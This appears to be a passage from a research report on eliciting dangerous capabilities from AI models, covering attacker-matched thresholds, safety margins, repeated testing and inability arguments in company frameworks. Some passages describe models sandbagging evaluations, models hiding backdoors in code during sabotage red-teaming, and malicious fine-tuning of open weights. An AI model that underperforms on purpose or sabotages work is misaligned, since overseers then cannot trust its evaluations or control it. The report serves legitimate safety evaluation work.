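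The protocol doesn't fully match either definition. It standardises how people search without fixing the prompt or scaffold they end up with, like the recipe that gives every model the same 40 hours of tuning. Two teams that follow it could still get different scores, because one may be better at elicitation, but an auditor could compare their records and see why. The protocol is therefore useful for seeking the best achievable performance, but it is poorly suited to getting identical verdicts from different testers.

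AISI's protocol has already influenced international practice, since the Network adopted its three-way division of tasks. Formal standards are at an earlier stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

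### Declaring and justifying assumptions

A careful record shows what testers did, but it doesn't show why their result should apply to anything outside the test. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions that connect the two. For a model that already exists, they identify three main ones:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
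- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities adequately.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for developers that use today's tests to predict the abilities of future models. Independent experts would review the justifications, and developers could hold back details that might give attackers new ideas. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart think it should still run the tests, but nobody should use the results to draw conclusions about the model beyond those tests.

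The developer of the invented model would have to explain why a score of 43% with 4 million tokens shows that the model is safe. The developer would need to assume that attackers won't spend more than about 13 million tokens per task, and that nobody will find a way to raise the score by 7 points at the official budget while the model is in use. An expert could reject the first assumption immediately, because AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. The second is more plausible at release, but anyone who knew how often scaffolds had improved on similar tasks would question it, and it turns out to be false within a year. The fixed protocol alone would not have required the developer to state either assumption.

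Developers might respond with boilerplate that commits them to nothing. Expert review is meant to prevent this, but it will work only if reviewers can reject a justification. Even a weak declaration has some value, because it records a dated claim that people can later compare with what happened.

There is more disagreement about what should happen when a justification fails. Barnett and Thiergart say that the development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify the assumption of full elicitation for a model that acts by itself, and that some of the assumptions about future models can't be justified at all. Together, these positions would halt much of today's frontier development. Some people would welcome that, but a regulator that doesn't want it can still require the declarations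 and decide separately what to do about the gaps they reveal.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about misuse, where they think a developer may be able to justify its elicitation if its testers have advantages that attackers lack. For example, the testers might fine-tune a version of the model without safety training, while the public can only send prompts to a monitored service. An attacker would then have to get more out of the restricted model than the testers got out of the unrestricted one. This justification holds only while the weights stay secret. If the developer publishes them or someone steals them, attackers can use the same methods as the testers, without a time limit.

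## Thresholds matched to what an attacker could do

An attacker-matched threshold is a compromise between a fixed protocol and an unlimited search. The rule's authors describe an attacker, and the model has the capability if that attacker could bring it to the dangerous level. If *A_k* is again the best score that attacker *k* can reach, now with that attacker's own budget *b_k*, the model crosses the threshold when:

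**A_k(M, b_k, t) ≥ T**

The description of the attacker determines what elicitation testers must do, as the protocol does under a specified-effort threshold. For example, somebody with a chemistry degree, $10,000 and an ordinary account can send prompts and run published scaffolds, but can't change the weights. A group that has stolen the weights can also fine-tune them, so testers have to fine-tune the model too.

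Testers can't observe *A_k*, so they try to do at least as well as the attacker would and treat their own best score as an upper bound. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a simple version of this argument. The developer tries to misuse its own model without causing real harm, and if it fails, an outsider should fail too. They call the argument naive because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer. To compensate, they would give the red team (the people who play the attacker) advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them.

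Those two advantages help only when the red team is testing safeguards. To measure what the model can do without safeguards, testers need other advantages, such as a helpful-only model, better training data or a larger token budget. No one yet knows how large an advantage would make up for the attacker's extra effort.

### The wording of company frameworks and the EU Code

Anthropic has changed its approach twice. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its early method specified a level of effort, which included using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced.

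Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, set out the attacker-matched standard. A model passed only if researchers with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from it. They had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore test it without safety training. They had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. The policy also accounted for later improvements, but only in techniques available to a moderately resourced group, which excluded those that needed confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure.

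A written standard doesn't guarantee good testing. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but both techniques were public and inexpensive, so a competent attacker would probably have tried them.

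The 2026 rewrite of the policy dropped the elicitation clause. Version 3.4, in force since July, describes the attacker in the thresholds themselves. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses it if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but doesn't specify how much. It says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

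OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also defines its biological thresholds by the type of attacker. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and it can reach the Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The hacking thresholds depend more on the target, which is "reasonably hardened" at the High level. OpenAI aims to use the best available scaffolds to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, and to fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that the framework doesn't discuss the details of capability evaluations.

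OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian rules. In it, the company treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It therefore adds "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they should be.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, Google similarly aims to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute and other augmentations, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with the model. It accepts that others may put significantly more effort into elicitation, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. But "appropriate" is vague enough that a tester who expects attackers to spend $10 on each attempt and one who expects them to spend $1,000 could both reasonably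 claim to follow this wording.

The appendix on elicitation in the EU's code of practice, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, combines two standards. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, and these must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected context of use. The two standards can differ, because state-of-the-art elicitation goes beyond what a novice could do, while even the best public techniques may fall short of what a government with secret methods could do. In the second case, the developer may have no way of closing the gap.

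The code also requires risk tiers, levels of risk defined by what a model can do. Each risk needs at least one tier that the developer's models have not yet reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer might write these tiers. A model reaches METR's sample tier for hacking if, after elicitation, it solves half of the challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and if attacks using it would cost no more than hiring human experts for the same work. METR does not present the sample as a recommendation.

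The cost condition sets a budget for the attacker without fixing a number of tokens. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. AISI's hacking runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so $1,200 would pay for about 120 of them. A tester who stopped after ten runs would have used only about a twelfth of this tier's implied budget.

### What developers report doing

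In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported with the requirements of the EU code. It found descriptions of elicitation for three of them:

| Developer and model | Attempts and inference compute | Tools and scaffolds | Prompts and model versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits on hacking tasks; five attempts at long virology questions | Code editor, terminal and automatic summaries on hacking tasks | New prompts based on an analysis of failures; helpful-only versions in weapons tests |
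| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts at hacking exercises; several at AI research tasks | Tools on hacking tasks | Helpful-only versions and other prompts "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks; 50 retries in tests of deception | Tools on hacking tasks; scaffolds that prompt the model to reflect on its work | Open-ended prompts over several turns in weapons and hacking tests |

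The entry for each of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done more than they published, but outsiders can't check.

Even the fuller reports don't establish which attackers the testing matched. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 1% of independent attempts. Twelve attempts have an 11% chance of producing at least one success, and 50 have a 39% chance. An attacker who makes 500 attempts, and can check which one worked, has a more than 99% chance. A test of twelve attempts is therefore a poor match for an attacker who can automate the attack, unless the testers use the results to estimate what many more attempts would achieve.

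Google's AI research tests used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, both of which total about 32 hours. These details are useful because the best way to divide the time varies between tasks. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 is harder to interpret because it doesn't specify which evaluations used which prompts, scaffolds and specially trained versions.

The comparison gives no figures for staff time, although skilled work often determines how good an elicitation is. A year later, SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra did include dates, which show that its testers had four days before their preliminary findings. The testers had an advantage over most attackers because they could use less protected versions of the model, but an attacker can work on the same model for months.

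### Whether the red team matches the attackers

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what a person could do with a model by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in its deployment brings out dangerous behaviour. Both need a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

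For human attackers, Redwood Research's test is whether the red team is more capable than the people it represents. Suppose a developer employs 100 full-time contractors to play lone terrorists. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each is probably more skilled. If they fail to reach the dangerous level with the same access or better, the real attackers would probably fail too.

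One success may be all that matters, and a large group of amateurs can be more likely to produce one than a few experts, so comparing average skill isn't enough. Suppose 20 expert testers each have an independent 2% chance of finding a dangerous method. The chance that at least one finds it is about 33%. For 1,000 amateurs who each have an independent 0.1% chance, it is about 63%. In practice, neither group's attempts would be independent. Testers who share an office may all miss the same idea, which is one reason to include outsiders in the red team. For a similar reason, Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team from the people who develop the safeguards.

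No red team is more capable than all the people who work with open models combined. Redwood Research thinks a red team can still keep up with lone terrorists, because it can read the same published research. That argument holds at a given date, for attackers who depend on published methods. It doesn't cover a state with its own research programme, and a developer can't reproduce in advance what the whole machine learning community will work out over the coming years.

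### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone could download the weights and fine-tune them, so tests of the model as released would have underestimated the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before release, using a method called malicious fine-tuning.

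The imagined attacker was technically skilled and had good training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning to make the model comply with harmful requests. They then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web while doing them. They also trained it to hack, using capture-the-flag exercises like those in InterCode-CTF.

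They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public, and with open-weight models from other developers. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with the other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

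By Redwood Research's test, this was a strong proxy for most attackers of the time. Few criminals could have matched OpenAI's staff and training software, and an attacker with a few thousand dollars would have had to use far fewer resources much more efficiently. A government with private biological data might have done better than OpenAI.

The comparison with o3 carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement of o3. If OpenAI had under-elicited o3, then scoring below o3 would not show that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. The comparison with other open-weight models can miss a large increase that happens in small steps. If ten developers in turn each release an open-weight model that scores 2 points higher than the last, each can truthfully claim a marginal increase, but together they raise the best available score by 20 points.

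The test also used methods from August 2025, so it is good evidence about the day of release but weaker evidence about later years.

### Which attacker to match

The choice of attacker can reverse a verdict. In this invented example, the figures are each attacker's chance of carrying out a particular attack:

| Attacker | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice with an ordinary account | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
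| Criminal group with a good scaffold | 25% | 48% | 23 points |
| State with stolen weights | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The most capable attacker may gain the least from the model, even though it can elicit the most from it. Only the state reaches a threshold of a 50% chance of success with the model, although the model hardly helps the state. The novice and the criminal group reach a threshold of a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of success, but the state doesn't.

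Matching the strongest attacker is therefore not always the cautious choice. If developers test only whether a model adds to what a state can already do, they could clear a model that is very useful to thousands of novices. They can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of attacker, with different safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI do roughly this in biology, with one threshold for people with basic training and a higher one for experts or well-resourced teams. Whether novices or experts matter more depends on how many people might try to build a weapon and how much worse an expert's weapon would be.

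The attacker also determines which safeguards make sense. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy left the most capable state programmes out of one of its security standards, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning is sound if the testing covered those programmes, since a red team that plays a novice learns little about what a state could do with stolen weights.

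To measure an increase, testers also have to choose what the attacker would have without the model. If they compare a new model with last year's, and last year's was already helpful, the increase may look small even if the total help from AI is large. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed starting point, small improvements add up and eventually cross the threshold. But the comparison gets harder to run over time, because testers have to either recruit people who can set aside what they have learned from newer models or estimate how people would have done without that knowledge.

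### How an attacker's budget grows

An attacker who fits a fixed description, such as a novice with $1,000, can do more each year as tokens become cheaper and people publish better scaffolds. At about $10 a run, $1,000 pays for about 100 runs. If the price halved every year, the same money would pay for about 800 runs three years from now. To allow for this drop in price, testers would have to spend about $8,000 now to represent an attacker with $1,000 then.

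Attackers also need less skill over time, as experts turn difficult methods into programs that novices can run. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting improvements in widely accessible techniques, but admitted that estimating future effects was very difficult. Anthropic also considered that somebody might steal the model in the months after testing, which would let an attacker who could previously only send prompts fine-tune it.

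A developer that controls the weights can repeat the test as attackers improve, and can add safeguards if necessary. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer has to estimate what attackers will be able to do with it for as long as people keep copies.

### Risks without a human attacker

When the danger is that a model automates AI research or acts against its developer, there may be no attacker whose budget testers could match. Google has a partial answer for AI research. It doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold. The developer's engineers already have a strong incentive to get the best work out of the model, and their results are less likely than a short test to miss an ability.

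OpenAI and Anthropic also define part of their thresholds by results. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

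Such measures detect a capability only after it has had an effect, which may be late, and they can miss it entirely. Under Anthropic's current definition, a model that greatly speeds up research does not cross this part of the threshold if other factors slow research enough to cancel the gain. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at its existing rate. That may be a sensible way to judge the risk, but it means steady progress doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic also has a more direct criterion, which is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

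Ordinary work reveals even less about a model's capacity for sabotage, because nobody wants the model to sabotage their work. Testers can have a red team prompt the model to attempt it. In an experiment Redwood Research describes, the red team prompted models to hide backdoors (secret ways to gain access) in the code they wrote. The researchers then conservatively estimated how many backdoors a model might insert in real use. This works if the model does its best when told to attack. If it holds back, even a skilled and well-funded red team can't guarantee an upper bound on the sabotage it is capable of.

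Fine-tuning helps only if the model also holds back on the training tasks. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five chosen at random and test it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case the training may do nothing to correct the problem. Redwood Research points out that a model that underperforms on only a few tasks may produce a noticeably unusual pattern, while underperforming on many makes ordinary training more likely to remove the behaviour. The pattern is hard to spot for unfamiliar skills, since nobody knows how well the model should do.

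Testers also can't treat human skill as the limit of a model's performance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so human demonstrations may not bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI would respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The second option depends on testers justifying that bound without seeing the model's full performance.

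Testers can still set a budget based on the model's deployment instead of an attacker. The EU code's requirement to match the expected context of use suggests this approach. If a company plans to let a model work for a week on its internal systems, with access to its code and a billion tokens, a one-hour test with a million tokens and no access is a poor guide to what the model could do there. The developer can know these resources in advance because it grants them. Testers would also have to check whether the model could obtain more computing power or accounts by itself, because the planned budget would then no longer limit what it could do.

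## Safety margins, repeated testing and action after release

A developer can prepare in two ways for elicitation methods that haven't been invented yet. It can leave a safety margin, which means adding safeguards while the model still tests well below the dangerous level, or it can test the model again after release and act on the result. The margin only has to last until the next test, so a developer that tests often can keep a smaller one, provided it can still act on a bad result.

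### Effective compute and the first triggers

The earliest frameworks gave numbers for both the margin and the interval between tests, in a unit called effective compute. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, a new model has *K* times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the older one would have with *K* times the training compute. Suppose a developer trains two models with the same amount of compute but uses better methods for the second. If the second does as well as the first would have with four times the compute, it has four times the effective compute.

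In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic was mainly worried about overshooting a threshold during training, because thorough tests take time and a model keeps improving in the meantime. It therefore designed its tests to give a warning below the level it considered dangerous, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute, and promised to test after every fourfold increase. Suppose the warning comes at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. A model that narrowly avoids the warning at 99 units is next tested at 396. While the testers work, effective compute can grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 600.

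Effective compute doesn't capture most improvements in elicitation. Anthropic planned to track effective compute with measures such as a model's error in predicting unseen text, which stays the same when somebody writes a better scaffold. Its policy therefore also required a test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's latest revision, dates the framework's first version to May 2024. In that version, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It required early-warning tests that a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the critical level. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds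 to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This estimate is consistent with increasing parameters and training tokens by the same factor, since each would then grow by the square root of 6, or about 2.4.

Google DeepMind's margin equaled its testing interval, so it included no allowance for the time that testing takes. The company also treated training and fine-tuning as alternatives, but a developer can make progress on both in the same three months.

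### What the later versions kept

| Framework | Test after this much growth in effective compute | Test after this much time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months | 6-fold |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6-fold, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4-fold | 6 months of elicitation progress | No number |
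| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number | No test interval, but a risk report every 3 to 6 months | No number |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests in October 2024 because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to run comprehensive tests and improve their methods. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and argued that the extra days had produced better elicitation. A longer interval allows better testing but needs a larger safety margin. If better elicitation has the same effect as doubling training compute every three months, it has the same effect as quadrupling it over six.

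Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in the same revision. The review found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish it, and that Anthropic's techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk small as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later. The new policy instead required informal forecasts of how much the test results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next full round of testing.

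The 2024 version kept six months of progress in elicitation as a trigger for testing, and applied it to existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic counted those six months in calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of new techniques. A fixed schedule is easy to follow, but if a major new scaffold appeared a week after a test, the next scheduled test could be almost six months away. The executive responsible for the policy could order a full assessment sooner, but didn't have to.

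Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has no trigger based on effective compute. Anthropic instead publishes risk reports that cover all its publicly deployed models and include evaluation results for each. The policy doesn't require those results to come from new tests with the latest elicitation methods. Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports in some cases, such as when it deploys a significantly more capable model, but not when a new technique makes an old model more capable. It can still investigate such a technique immediately, but the policy no longer sets a numerical threshold at which it must.

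Google DeepMind has published three more versions since its first, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

### How large a margin should be

A margin in effective compute has to cover everything that might improve between two tests. If training and elicitation both improve, their effects multiply:

**margin needed = growth from further training × gain from better elicitation**

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Anthropic's original sixfold margin would cover a fivefold gain if the model's weights stayed the same. But if the developer had also increased effective compute fourfold through training since the last test, the margin needed would be 4 × 5 = 20. A sixfold margin would then leave room for an elicitation gain of only 1.5. Even with fixed weights, two successive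 fivefold gains would need a margin of 25, although the true figure is probably lower because such techniques overlap.

The conversion into training compute is too rough to support a precise margin. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated that further training PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers, which produced Minerva, was worth about 5 times the training compute on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and about 1,700 times on MATH, a harder set. Adding a majority vote among the model's answers raised the estimates to 6 times and 1.2 million times. They found some of these figures implausibly high and suspected that their fitted curve didn't describe how performance grows with compute. A direct comparison between models still put the gain from the extra training above 67 times on MATH and below 9 times on GSM8K. The same technique could therefore exceed a sixfold margin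 on one task and stay within it on another.

The gain can also change with model size. If it does, the estimate depends on whether the developer measures how much more compute the plain model would need to match the improved one, or how much less compute the improved model could use and still match the plain one. Davidson and colleagues warn against extrapolating their figures to larger models, and all of their examples date from 2023 or earlier.

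Stating the margin as a test score avoids this conversion. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering either the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model must pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 tests, in which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and passing half the tasks triggered a warning. The low pass mark allows for an attacker who makes repeated attempts and checks the results. It doesn't cover a new technique that raises the success rate from 2% to 40%, because at 2% the task would have counted as failed.

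A developer can also estimate the margin from past improvements. Suppose it has kept an old model for three years and re-tested it every six months with the best new methods, and the model's score rose by 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 14 percentage points. The average gain is 5.5 points, but a margin of that size would have been too small twice. A margin of 14 points would have been enough every time. However, if the next period is like the previous six, there is a one-in-seven chance that its gain will be the largest of the seven and exceed that margin.

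Gains of this kind can be much larger. A better harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the dangerous level had been 30% on those games, a developer that required safeguards at half that level, 15%, would not have applied them based on the first score, even though the model could exceed 30% with the better harness.

The margin must also cover what testers missed on the day of the test. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han model a set of tests that can underestimate how dangerous a system is but never overestimate it. In the simplest case, the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger. If *d* is the distance between the warning level and the dangerous level, and *a* is the average amount by which the tests fall short, then:

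**chance of a warning by the time the model reaches the dangerous level = 1 − e^(−d/a)**

A margin equal to the average shortfall gives a 63% chance of a warning in time, twice the average gives 86%, and three times gives 95%. If tests fall short by 5 points on average, the developer would need a 15-point margin to be 95% sure of a warning. The paper shows that correcting for the average shortfall isn't enough, but it is theoretical and doesn't estimate the shortfall of any real test.

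For the model with a dangerous level of 60%, a cautious developer might add 15 points for abilities its testers missed and 14 for improvements over the next six months. It would then require extra safeguards once the model scored 31%. Both allowances are deliberately high, so their sum may be more than the developer needs. An excessive margin puts expensive safeguards on harmless models.

Anthropic's first policy allowed for warnings that came too early. If further analysis confirmed that the model was not close to the dangerous level, Anthropic could design new tests, update the policy and continue training. A developer needs some procedure like this but can also abuse it, because a developer eager to release a model has a reason to decide that the warning was a false alarm.

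### Why a red team can't replace later tests

A safety margin for future methods is necessary even when a red team outmatches today's attackers. Redwood Research points out that no team can stand in for the whole machine learning community, whose methods attackers will use in later years. A larger budget today doesn't solve this, because the team still can't draw on research that hasn't been published.

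Redwood Research suggests that developers forecast improvements in elicitation and monitor them through repeated tests. Each test covers a short period in which the available scaffolds and training methods are assumed not to change. The red team only has to match the attackers for that period, which is much easier than matching them indefinitely. When the methods improve, the developer tests again. This approach works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers. Otherwise, the developer can still discover that the model has become dangerous but can't respond effectively.

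Regular tests can leave a long gap even for a secure model. Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month of the trigger. If somebody discovered a powerful method the day after one round, and nobody ordered an earlier assessment, the developer might not reach a decision about it for seven months, and would then need time to add safeguards. A developer could shorten the gap by also testing whenever a new method produced a large gain on public benchmarks. But attackers may keep their methods private, and Davidson and colleagues list how to identify dangerous new techniques quickly as an unsolved policy question.

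### When the developer still controls the model

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after a bad result. Anthropic's 2023 policy set out what would happen if a released model turned out to be under-elicited and could in fact pass the tests:

1. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers.
2. It would check existing uses for serious risks that amounted to a safety emergency.
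3. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly.
4. It would then investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy to prevent a repeat.

Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model completely, because a model that passed the tests would still be some distance from the dangerous level. This is a good reason to combine repeated testing with a margin, which gives the developer time to act. But the discovery that reveals the problem may also use up the margin. If a new technique improves a model as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would, it can take the model from just below the warning level to well past the dangerous one, leaving the developer no time to act.

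The developer can also watch how people use the model between tests. Davidson and colleagues suggest analysing the model's inputs and outputs, restricting particular features and limiting how often people can use it. A developer might notice that one customer's scaffold gets unusually good results on hacking tasks, and block it before testers have tried anything similar. Davidson and colleagues think this kind of monitoring could reduce the need for both large margins and exhaustive elicitation.

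Withdrawing a model stops further use but doesn't undo what has already happened. If a user obtained a working protocol for a weapon in March, the user still has it after the developer restricts the model in April. For threats in which one success is enough, a hosted model also needs a safety margin that covers the period before the developer can respond.

### When other people have the weights

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still test the model again, warn governments, help potential targets improve their defences, or decide not to publish its next model. But it can't change the copies that other people hold, so the original safety margin has to cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as the model could be useful to an attacker.

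Under the invented record of gains, the hosted model needed 14 points for future improvements because the developer would test it again after six months. An open-weight model that attackers might use for three years would need all 33 points if the same gains occurred again. Adding the 15 points for abilities that testers missed would bring the total margin to 48, so the developer should publish the weights only if the model scored below 12%. A longer period would need a larger margin unless the gains slowed down.

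Measured in effective compute, the margin grows even faster with the period it has to cover. If better elicitation is worth a doubling of training compute every year, a six-month margin is about 1.4-fold and a five-year margin is 32-fold. Nobody knows whether gains would continue at a steady rate for that long. Davidson and colleagues leave open whether there is a ceiling on the total improvement from elicitation techniques. A known ceiling would be especially useful to developers of open-weight models, because it would limit the margin they need. Without one, even a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss does not settle how large the margin should be.

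Better defences can reduce the safeguards a model needs. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for reducing a model's safeguards if, for example, biological or cyber defences improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. It excluded information that became available through other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom in which each company uses another's release to justify its own. A developer of an open-weight model could also take expected defences into account, but it would be relying on other people to build them, and couldn't withdraw the model if they didn't.

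A hosted model becomes much like an open-weight one for anyone who steals its weights. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed some headroom both for theft and for people who improve a model through the company's own fine-tuning service. These cases need different margins because a company can close its fine-tuning service, but a thief can keep the weights and wait for better methods. A margin that lasts until the next scheduled test is therefore too small for a stolen model. To rely on repeated testing, a developer also needs security good enough to keep the weights from the attackers it is worried about.

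A developer could host a model for a year, test it again as elicitation methods improve, and publish the weights only if the results stay far enough below the dangerous level. It would then have observed a year of improvement that it would otherwise have had to forecast. It would still need a margin for later years, but it could base that margin on how quickly that model's results had improved.

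## When a capability cannot be ruled out

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to several models, saying that they could no longer rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold, but not claiming that they had. This reverses the burden of proof. A developer that adds safeguards unless tests exclude the capability will respond to doubt with stronger protection, whereas one that waits for tests to show the capability will release the model with ordinary protection.

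Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model already needed the higher standard if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 separates two kinds of test. A dangerous model should pass a *rule-out* test, so a failure suggests that the model is below the threshold. A *rule-in* test is hard enough that a pass suggests the model has crossed it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need trials with human participants and are much harder to run. A model can therefore pass the rule-out tests before anybody has good results from the rule-in tests, and its level of protection then depends on where the burden of proof lies.

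A capability is harder to rule out when the elicitation is in doubt. Suppose a developer will skip the extra safeguards only if the chance that a model has the capability is below 10%. In the earlier example of a skilled search, the team would have found the capability 80% of the time, so its failure to find it lowered the chance from 30% to about 8%. This developer could therefore rule the capability out. If the team would have found it only half the time, the chance would have fallen only to about 18%. It is also harder to rule out a capability in a stronger model. If experts start at 60%, the chance is still 23% after the better team finds nothing.

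### How an inability argument works

A developer that rules out a capability relies on an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it can't do the harm:

1. Nobody could use the model to cause the harm unless the model could do a certain easier task.
2. Testers tried to get the model to do that task and failed.
3. If the model could do the task, the testers would have succeeded.
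4. The model therefore can't do the task, so nobody could use it to cause the harm.

Step 3 is the premise about elicitation. Without it, the argument establishes only that the testers failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example from hacking. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. For each skill, it chose a test and set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold. Earlier models had missed at least one mark, and partly for this reason OpenAI judged them to be below its High level.

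A model that passes all three tests isn't necessarily at the High level, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, one covers only web applications, and another uses a simulated network without the defences of a hardened target. A pass therefore removes the developer's reason for thinking the model is safe but doesn't prove that it is dangerous, so the developer can accurately say that it cannot rule out the High level.

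Elicitation can fall short for ordinary reasons, such as using prompts designed for a different model. On one of Anthropic's sets of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that the gap was partly due to prompts and settings it had optimised mainly for the older model. Both scores were well below the rule-out threshold of 0.6, so better prompts might not have changed the conclusion.

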